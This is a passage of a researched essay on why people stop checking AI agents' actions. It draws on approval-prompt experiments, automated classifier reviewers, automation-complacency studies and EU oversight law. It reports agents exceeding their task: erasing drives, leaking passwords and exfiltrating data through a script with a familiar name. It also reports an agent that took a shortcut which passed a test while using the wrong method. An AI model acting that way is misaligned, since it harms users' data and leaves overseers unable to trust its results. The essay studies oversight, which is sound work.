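Two of these reviewers have the approval rate that Anthropic reported in August, but one stops every dangerous request and the other stops none. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer requests that anyone would want to refuse.

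A reviewer with a high approval rate may still be careful. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the real requests it receives, but Trębacz and colleagues report that it rejected 90% of the actions in a synthetic test where the agent went too far. They could calculate the rejection rate because they knew which actions it should reject. Researchers can measure human reviewers in the same way by planting errors for them to catch.

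### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

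The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in the user's place, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these numbers.

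| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so they added little as a second check.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

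Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Keeping people as alert as they were at the start would not, by itself, prevent most of the misses.

With more than a thousand testers, chance has little effect on the result, and the 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 15.7%. How well the result applies to ordinary work is less certain. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Developers on a real project have more reason to be careful and a better idea of what the agent should be doing. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, so the result could be biased in either direction.

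Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and poor results for manual approval would strengthen the case for that change. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu saying, before the results came out, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in the experiment, and a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. However, an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate test.

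These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of working developers, but even at three times that rate, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands. The experiment is less informative about people who review every command carefully. Anthropic had conceded in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

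### People catch more when they expect trouble

People do much better when they are looking for bad requests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The data cover more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions. Players caught 66% of the threats on average, and 88% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer.

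Anthropic also described its planted commands as clearly dangerous, and its testers missed most of them. The comparison is loose because the commands and the people differed, but the game suggests that many people can recognise a destructive command if they are watching for one. The testers probably missed the commands mainly because they didn't really look (*u* in the earlier formula), and less often because looking didn't reveal the danger (*d*).

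The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything, even though the game was about spotting threats.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who did not work in the software industry. One group of 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by an imaginary assistant handling a day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

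Participants blocked 60% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94% of the ones the task required. The first figure rises to 68% without one item, in which the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the call, perhaps because they found it helpful. Despite this level of care, participants took only about eight seconds per prompt to decide.

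| Study | Who answered | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 paid testers | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Browser game (scalex.dev) | Players of over 40,000 games | About 34% | 66% |
| Simulated day (Yan) | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 60% |

The two higher catch rates come from short studies in which at least a third of the requests were bad. Before the simulated day, Yan had also asked participants what they would want an assistant to do without permission. Real agents make bad requests much less often, so everyday work is probably closer to the conditions of Anthropic's experiment. But Yan's participants show that ordinary people can tell good requests from bad ones to some extent when the prompts are few and clearly written.

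### When the prompt doesn't show the consequences

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A user can read the command carefully and still not know what it will do.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some agents had erased whole drives or leaked passwords. The researchers identified problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had lacked the information the user needed to judge the request. A few reports involved both problems.

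In one of their examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted in order to save time could also have been approving later edits to other files.

Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains. The user would have to read that file to know whether the command was safe.

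Players of the browser game also had trouble spotting threats hidden behind familiar script names. They missed 53% of these, compared with 28% of the other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65% of them approved. The name suggests a harmless report on the program, but the command ran a script that sent data to an outside address. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the contents of the script.

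The 290 reports show that some failures would have happened even with an attentive user, because the prompt didn't contain the information needed to refuse the request. They can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. Eighty-three of the reports describe a weakness without demonstrating any harm.

### How developers say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

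Most participants described checking some requests more carefully than others. They looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at requests they did not expect (64%). The interviewees also considered whether an action fitted the task they had set. One said they would probably refuse a request for something unrelated. Almost all the survey respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, though 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

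Selective checking works only if people can tell at a glance which requests deserve a closer look. They can for a command that obviously deletes files, but not for "npm run analyze", which looks routine. Reading a file can also be dangerous if it contains passwords, and players of the browser game missed 35% of the threats in the category that covered reading stored credentials.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably take the same care with its approval prompts. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to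 chance.

The "at least one of seven" threshold is easy to reach, and the share who often approved without close review was lower for any single type of action, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even so, the result weakens the common defence that quick approvals are safe because developers will catch any problem when they review the code. A command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the finished program.

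Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because frequent users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Both surveys rely on self-reports, however, and people who admit to careless approvals may just be more candid.

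### Interrupting instead of approving

A user who approves everything may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work the agent does without waiting for the user.

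Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is the best evidence that people can stop approving individual actions and still oversee the agent.

Some of the increase in interruptions may only replace refusals at prompts. Someone in Manual mode can stop the agent by answering "no" to a prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users gave missing context or a correction as the reason for 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions were the same for experienced users, they would have interrupted to correct the agent or give it context in about 3% of turns.

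Interrupting an agent also comes too late for some actions. A developer who sees the agent taking a poor approach can stop it and lose a few minutes of work, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Interrupting also depends on somebody watching, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work.

### Phones, prescriptions and browsers

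People clicked through prompts long before coding agents existed. Early versions of Android listed the permissions an app requested before the user installed it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied this screen in *Android Permissions* (2012), with a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

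Approval prompts from coding agents are arguably harder to judge than Android permission prompts. As Salerno and colleagues point out, the Android studies dealt with access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent may ask to run a command it has only just chosen. The developer has to work out both what the command will do and whether it suits the task.

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be unsafe, for example because two drugs interact. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Those rates have the same weakness as Anthropic's 97%, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about and has good reason to accept. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescriptions, Karen Nanji and colleagues therefore had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Doctors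 had overridden about half of the alerts, and about half of the sampled overrides were appropriate. Researchers could likewise grade a random sample of the commands that users approved.

People heed browser warnings more often. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and Chrome users continued past about a quarter, even though doing so took only a few clicks.

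The same people were not equally careful with every warning. When the browser could not confirm a site's identity, Firefox users ignored a third of the warnings and Chrome users ignored 70%. These warnings often appear because of a technical mistake by a legitimate site, so ignoring one is frequently harmless. Warnings about malicious software are less common and more often right. Approval prompts in a coding agent, by contrast, may appear dozens of times a day and nearly always concern commands that are safe to run.

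## Why people stop checking

Most checks find nothing wrong because most outputs are fine, so skipping a check usually saves time and does no harm. People may therefore sensibly decide that checking isn't worth the effort, or their attention may fade even though they still mean to check.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose that a checker cares only about their own time and money. They should check an output when

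*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that checking reveals it, *L* is the loss that catching the error avoids, and *c* is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that anyone who finds an error fixes it in time.

For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, a 20-second check costs $0.33. Suppose that one output in 500 is wrong and a check catches 70% of errors. If an error would cost $100, the average benefit of a check is 1/500 × 0.7 × $100, or $0.14, so the check isn't worth making. If an error would cost $1,000, the average benefit is $1.40 and the check is worthwhile. A check breaks even when an error would cost about $238.

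The answer depends heavily on *p*, the share of outputs that are wrong, which people rarely know. If one output in 50 were wrong, the check would be worth $1.40 even for a $100 loss. Someone who mistakenly believed the rate was one in 500 would follow the rule correctly and still skip the check.

Some lawyers who cited invented cases may have misjudged *p*, the chance that the AI made a case up. At $300 an hour, spending two minutes looking up a case costs $10. If the penalty for citing a fake is $5,000, a lawyer should look the case up unless *p* is below one in 500. Lawyers who skipped it probably underestimated the risk or never thought about it.

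### When someone else bears the loss

Often, the person who checks bears only part of the loss. If a developer approves a command that leaks customers' passwords, the customers suffer much of the harm. The table uses the same figures, except that the checker bears a tenth of the loss.

| Loss from an error | Average benefit to everyone | Average benefit to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.14 | $0.01 |
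| $1,000 | $1.40 | $0.14 |
| $10,000 | $14.00 | $1.40 |

The check costs $0.33. Whichever column one uses, it is worth making for a $10,000 loss but not for a $100 loss. For a $1,000 loss, it would leave everyone together $1.07 better off but the checker $0.19 worse off. The same conflict arises for any loss between about $238 and $2,381. A self-interested checker who skips these checks may be alert, so a reminder to pay attention would change nothing.

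Real people also care about their colleagues, their customers and the quality of their work, so the rule probably makes them look more selfish than they are.

### Checking a system that keeps improving

A better AI system lowers the error rate, *p*, which makes each check less worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to spend checking each draft. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. These results assume that the worker knows the true error rate.

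| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking each draft | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the worker saves eight minutes per draft, but just as many errors get through. Quality improves only once the system is so reliable that the worker stops checking altogether.

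The outcome is much worse when a worker trusts the system too much than when they trust it too little. Someone who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when 10% do, checks for less than a minute and lets errors through in about 8.5% of drafts. This saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting later damage. Distrusting the system by the same factor of ten loses only seven minutes.

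Most people probably start checking less carefully long before they have seen enough drafts to know the true error rate. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%.

Lijo's assumption about how the chance of finding an error grows with time affects the exact figures, but not the prediction that over-trust makes work no slower and no better. Lijo's only experiment used an AI reviewer, so it provides no direct evidence about people.

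### Attention that fades

Psychologists have other explanations, in which a person still wants to check but does it badly. One is habituation, where people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Approval fatigue is probably an example.

Vigilance also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

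People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An overseer of a reliable AI system is usually looking for errors that are also rare.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

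### What would tell the explanations apart

The economising and habituation accounts both predict that people check less carefully when errors are rare, so that finding can't tell us which is right. Changing the stakes is a better test, because people who economise should check more when an error would have worse consequences for them. Habituation gives no reason to expect this, at least when the outputs look the same as before.

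If people habituate, they will check less as they see more similar outputs, even when the stakes stay the same. Someone who weighs the effort of checking against its benefit, and already knows the error rate, should check the hundredth output as carefully as the first. But someone who is still learning the error rate has good reason to check less after a long run of correct outputs. A decline in checking is therefore convincing evidence of habituation only if people knew the error rate from the start.

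The evidence on approval prompts doesn't meet these standards. Testers' catch rates fell over a session, which looks like habituation, but the testers may also have been learning that most prompts were harmless. Users reject plans more readily than single commands, which looks like saving effort, but they also see fewer plans.

### Experiments that counted each check

Manzey and other researchers in Berlin ran a series of experiments that recorded each check people made. The participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and eventually it gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants could accept each diagnosis at once or first look at tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers had worked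 out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could tell from the clicks how much of the necessary checking each participant did.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis in an early version of the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Those who accepted it had generally not checked the aid's diagnoses properly, and inadequate checking was more common among people who had never seen the aid fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a much higher rate, 74%. The later experiments found rates between these two or below both.

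| Experiment | People using the aid | Checks made while the aid was right | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 | 93.5% | 43% |
| *Misuse of automation*, no earlier failure | 44 | 92.0% | 20% |
| *Misuse of automation*, one earlier failure | 44 | 97.4% | 4.5% |

The last two rows come from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), and their checking figures cover only the half of each group that worked with the aid for longer. The 60% in the first row is not directly comparable with the figures below it, because Bahner and colleagues counted all relevant readings, while the other two teams counted only those that were strictly necessary.

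Habituation does not explain the results of these experiments well. Bahner and colleagues found no decline in checking over nine faults, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant decline over 20. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants looked at fewer extra readings over time but kept checking the necessary ones, as someone would who wanted to save effort without taking more risk. Among participants in *Misuse of automation* who had not seen an earlier failure, 27% (six people) accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 14% (three people) did so after 20. Habituation would predict an increase, although these numbers are small.

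Some overseers who check too little seem to have done so from the beginning, rather than stopping over time. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, participants who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Neither group's checking changed significantly over those nine faults.

People checked less when checking took more effort, as the rule predicts. Participants in the 2012 experiment made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis required only two readings, and 93.1% when it required three or four. When they also had to adjust the system to verify the diagnosis, the figure fell to 91.1%. These differences are small, but the participants were volunteers with little else to do during the study.

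In *Misuse of automation*, seeing the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start also raised checking from 92.0% to 97.4%, and the difference lasted for the rest of the session. Someone following the rule would react this way, because a failure is evidence that *p* is higher than it seemed. All participants had already heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, so seeing a failure had an effect that the warning alone did not.

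People also seem to judge each function of a system separately. During training, Bahner and colleagues exposed half their participants to faults that the aid failed to report. These participants later watched the system more closely between alarms, and 18% of them missed the next unreported fault, compared with 80% of the others. But the participants who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, presumably because the diagnoses had always been right.

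Saving effort can't explain every case, however. Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent about as long on each reading as they had on earlier faults, whereas the people who caught the error slowed down. In another experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues questioned participants immediately afterwards. Eleven had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw.

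These people did all the work of checking and gained nothing from it, so a rational attempt to save effort does not explain their behaviour. They would look diligent in a click log. In the earlier formula, their *u* was 1 and the failure came at *d*.

The experiments may also have been too short to detect habituation. Participants saw at most about 20 correct diagnoses over a couple of hours, while someone using a coding agent may answer that many approval prompts in a morning and continue for months.

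### When the reward for being right goes up

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied the stakes, which none of the Berlin experiments did. They changed the bonus that people earned for completing a task properly with AI help. Overreliance fell as the bonus rose, but increased when the AI's explanations were made harder to understand, so that checking an answer with them took more effort. People also gave up some of their pay for the AI's help on a harder task, or for explanations that were easier to follow.

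This is the clearest evidence that people skip checks to save effort, because the bonus changed the value of a right answer without making errors more common. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. But they measured whether people followed wrong advice, not how often they checked it, so a larger bonus could also have worked by making people concentrate harder.

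Studies that keep the stakes fixed are harder to interpret. Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants received a task that looked ordinary but the AI handled badly. Those with the AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The consultants with the AI may have trusted it too much or decided that an experimental task didn't deserve much checking, and the published data fit either explanation.

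People can also choose a check that takes little effort but is nearly useless. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool at some point, but some asked the same chatbot that had given them the answer. This is easy to do, but *d* is likely to be low because the chatbot may repeat its mistake.

### A change that took 20 weeks

Changes in habits over months are harder to observe. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used desktop browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to follow 2,041 American users who took up a chatbot. They counted someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks of use, and compared adopters with people who took one up later.

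Adopters' use of traditional search engines hardly changed for about 20 weeks, then began to fall. Padilla and colleagues estimate that adopters then made about seven fewer searches a week than expected, a fall of 21.7%, compared with an average of 33 before adoption. The margin of error ranges from almost no change to 14 fewer searches a week. Searches that used question words such as "how" or "why" fell by about a third, but searches for a website by name did not fall significantly.

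Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as a period in which people learned to use chatbots. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* goes further and suggests that users first learned which questions a chatbot handled well, and only then stopped double-checking its answers with a web search. If that is right, they used their experience to decide when to skip the check, although a slowly forming habit could produce the same delay.

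The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had stopped double-checking, because they could see that a person had visited a chatbot but not what the person asked. Someone who used to search for recipes and now asks a chatbot makes fewer searches without having dropped any checks. The study does suggest that people's habits with a new tool can take months to settle, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon may capture only the cautious early period.

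### Losing the ability to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its human operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared to step in when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or compare possible answers, and beginners may never learn the skills needed to judge an agent's work.

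Loss of skill changes both sides of the checking rule. Suppose a programmer who now rarely writes code needs 40 seconds for the check instead of 20, and finds 35% of errors instead of 70%. The check then costs $0.67, and the break-even loss rises from $238 to about $952. The programmer has good reason to check less often, and so gets even less practice. Each decision that led to this point could have been sensible on its own.

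The 2012 spacecraft experiment provides a little evidence of lost skill. After two hours with the aid, participants had to work without it. Those who had received only diagnoses or advice, and had made the repairs themselves, controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start. Those whose aid had done everything for them did slightly worse than before. But Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in how often people diagnosed the faults correctly. Participants had kept practising diagnosis by checking the aid's diagnoses, which suggests that checking can preserve the ability to check.

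Two hours is too short to show the effects of years of delegation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. The argument is plausible for people who learned a job before using AI to do it, and may apply even more strongly to those who never did the job unaided, such as the developer who shipped a feature in an unfamiliar language because the code looked right.

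### Targets, colleagues and unclear responsibility

Employers influence every quantity in the checking rule except perhaps *p*. An employee processing 300 AI outputs in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. A 20-second check uses almost a quarter of that time and may lead to a missed target and an awkward conversation with a manager, which would matter much more to the employee than $0.33.

Targets that count only speed also reward people who don't check. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI-drafted one-page brief with two wrong figures. One checks the draft against the original documents, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. An employer who measures only time will think the second analyst is more than five times as productive, until someone else discovers the errors.

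Many users of AI agents face this conflict even without a manager. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same person has to pursue their own goal with the agent, approve its actions, judge whether its results are accurate and anticipate problems. Finishing the task brings an immediate reward, while successful oversight usually has no visible result.

Adding another reviewer can weaken the incentive further. With the original figures, checking an output that could cause a $500 loss is worth $0.70, about twice what the check costs. If a colleague will also check the output and independently catch 70% of errors, the first person's check prevents only the errors the colleague would miss. Its value falls to $0.21, which is less than it costs, so skipping it is reasonable as long as the colleague does check. If the colleague reasons the same way, nobody checks, and both may believe that the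 output has been reviewed.

People also follow the example of others. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who decide whether to verify AI output partly by watching one another. When they could see others using AI without checking it, overreliance spread and verification collapsed. Making checks easier did not solve the problem on its own, because the social pressure remained. When the simulated people could clearly see others checking, nearly everyone began to check.

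A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured this kind of imitation among real users of AI. But most workplaces resemble the bad case in that colleagues can easily see that someone finished a report in six minutes but rarely see anyone open the sources.

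## How disuse weakens the argument for human oversight

Companies and lawmakers often defend an AI system on the grounds that a person can check it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can inspect what the system does.
2. The person does inspect it.
3. Inspection reveals serious errors.
4. The person can act on what they find, and will do so in time.
5. So the remaining risk is acceptable.

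The premises correspond to *a*, *u*, *d* and *r* in the earlier formula. The conclusion also depends on how many errors the system makes and how much harm they do. Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims would make 100 serious errors a year if nobody checked it, and the agency could accept 20. Its overseers must then catch 80% of the errors. If inspection reveals 90% of errors and overseers act in time on 90% of those, they have to inspect almost 99% of the wrong outputs, because 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.8. If they inspect only half, about 60 errors remain.

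A system that makes very few errors may be acceptable even if nobody checks it. But then the case for using it depends on its reliability, and its developer should present evidence of that reliability.

### Where the argument appears

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the abilities that Article 14 says overseers must have, including understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and halting it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

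Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it without changing its wording.

| High-risk systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists in Annex III, such as education | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems connected with products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
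| Most systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

The word "effectively" suggests that oversight must be possible in practice and not only on paper. Still, the article mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, rather than whether they do it. As Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, the company that supplies a system must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses it, but that organisation doesn't clearly have to put the specified measures into practice. It does have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, but they can still approve everything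 without reading it.

Lawmakers did not intend oversight to be the only safeguard. A paragraph of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, directs oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". This makes the Act's approach more reasonable, but it also means that an overseer who doesn't look may leave in place the risks that the other safeguards missed.

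Product notices that tell users to check important information rely on an informal version of the same argument. They correctly warn that the product can make mistakes, but they describe what users should do, which may differ from what users actually do.

OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, explaining that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that users can't oversee an agent unless its builders have designed workable ways to do so.

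Governments make similar claims. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. In one, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended a tool that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county said the tool had few, if any, unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Green cites some supporting evidence from an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

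### Why "can check" does not mean "does check"

Without an evaluation like that, people often treat evidence that someone can check a system as evidence that someone does. Phrases such as "human in the loop" make this mistake easy because they can describe either situation. Passi and Singh observe that the phrase can make oversight seem to require only placing a person somewhere in the workflow.

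Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that drafts discharge letters, and says the system is safe because a doctor reviews every letter. The table compares the evidence the company might offer with the evidence that would support each premise.

| Premise | What the company offers | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor can inspect the letter | The letter appears on screen before it goes out | The doctor can also open the patient's record |
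| The doctor does inspect it | An "approve" button and a reminder to review | How often doctors compare faulty letters with the record |
| Inspection reveals serious errors | A demonstration with an obvious mistake | The share of planted errors that doctors find in ordinary work |
| The doctor acts in time | An "edit" button | The share of discovered errors that doctors correct before sending |

Every claim the company makes could be true even if doctors approve most letters after a glance. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, and testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so it isn't safe to assume that people use a check just because it exists.

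### A few careful readers

A low use rate would matter less if a few careful people protected everyone else. If 1% of readers open a source, and 1,000 people independently read the same page, the chance that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. A reference that almost nobody clicks can therefore help keep a public page accurate.

A reader who opens the source also has to notice the mistake and then correct or report it. If half of those who look notice the mistake, and a tenth of those report it, each reader has a 0.05% chance of reporting it.

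| What people read | Readers | Someone opens the source | Someone reports the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public page | 1,000 | 99.996% | 39% |
| A popular public page | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |
| A private chatbot answer | 1 | 1% | 0.05% |

On these figures, it takes 2,000 readers on average to produce one report, and the earlier readers have already seen the mistake. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. If they all skip the source because the page looks trustworthy, a larger audience adds little protection.

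When only one person sees a system's answer, careful users elsewhere can't catch its mistakes. They are more likely to protect others when the system makes the same mistake for many people, because one report may lead the company to fix it for all of them. But somebody at the company has to read the report and recognise the pattern.

### Checking when it matters

A low average rate of checking would also be harmless if people skipped only unimportant checks, and many people say they double-check when the stakes are high.

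However, people can know that a question is important without knowing which answers are wrong. The lawyers who cited invented cases presumably knew that court filings mattered but didn't know that the cases were invented.

People may get better at spotting suspicious outputs with experience. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine evaluate results, while users of an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again. They may be too pessimistic, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, but even experienced users need some sign that something is wrong.

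### Errors that look like successes

Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory includes an error that gave no such sign. A team there was testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group.

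That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the test. Passi and Singh quote a description of the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The shortcut could easily have failed with other data. For example, if three flies averaged 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, an agent that used only the second would report the correct average of 10, but one that used only the first would report 4. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

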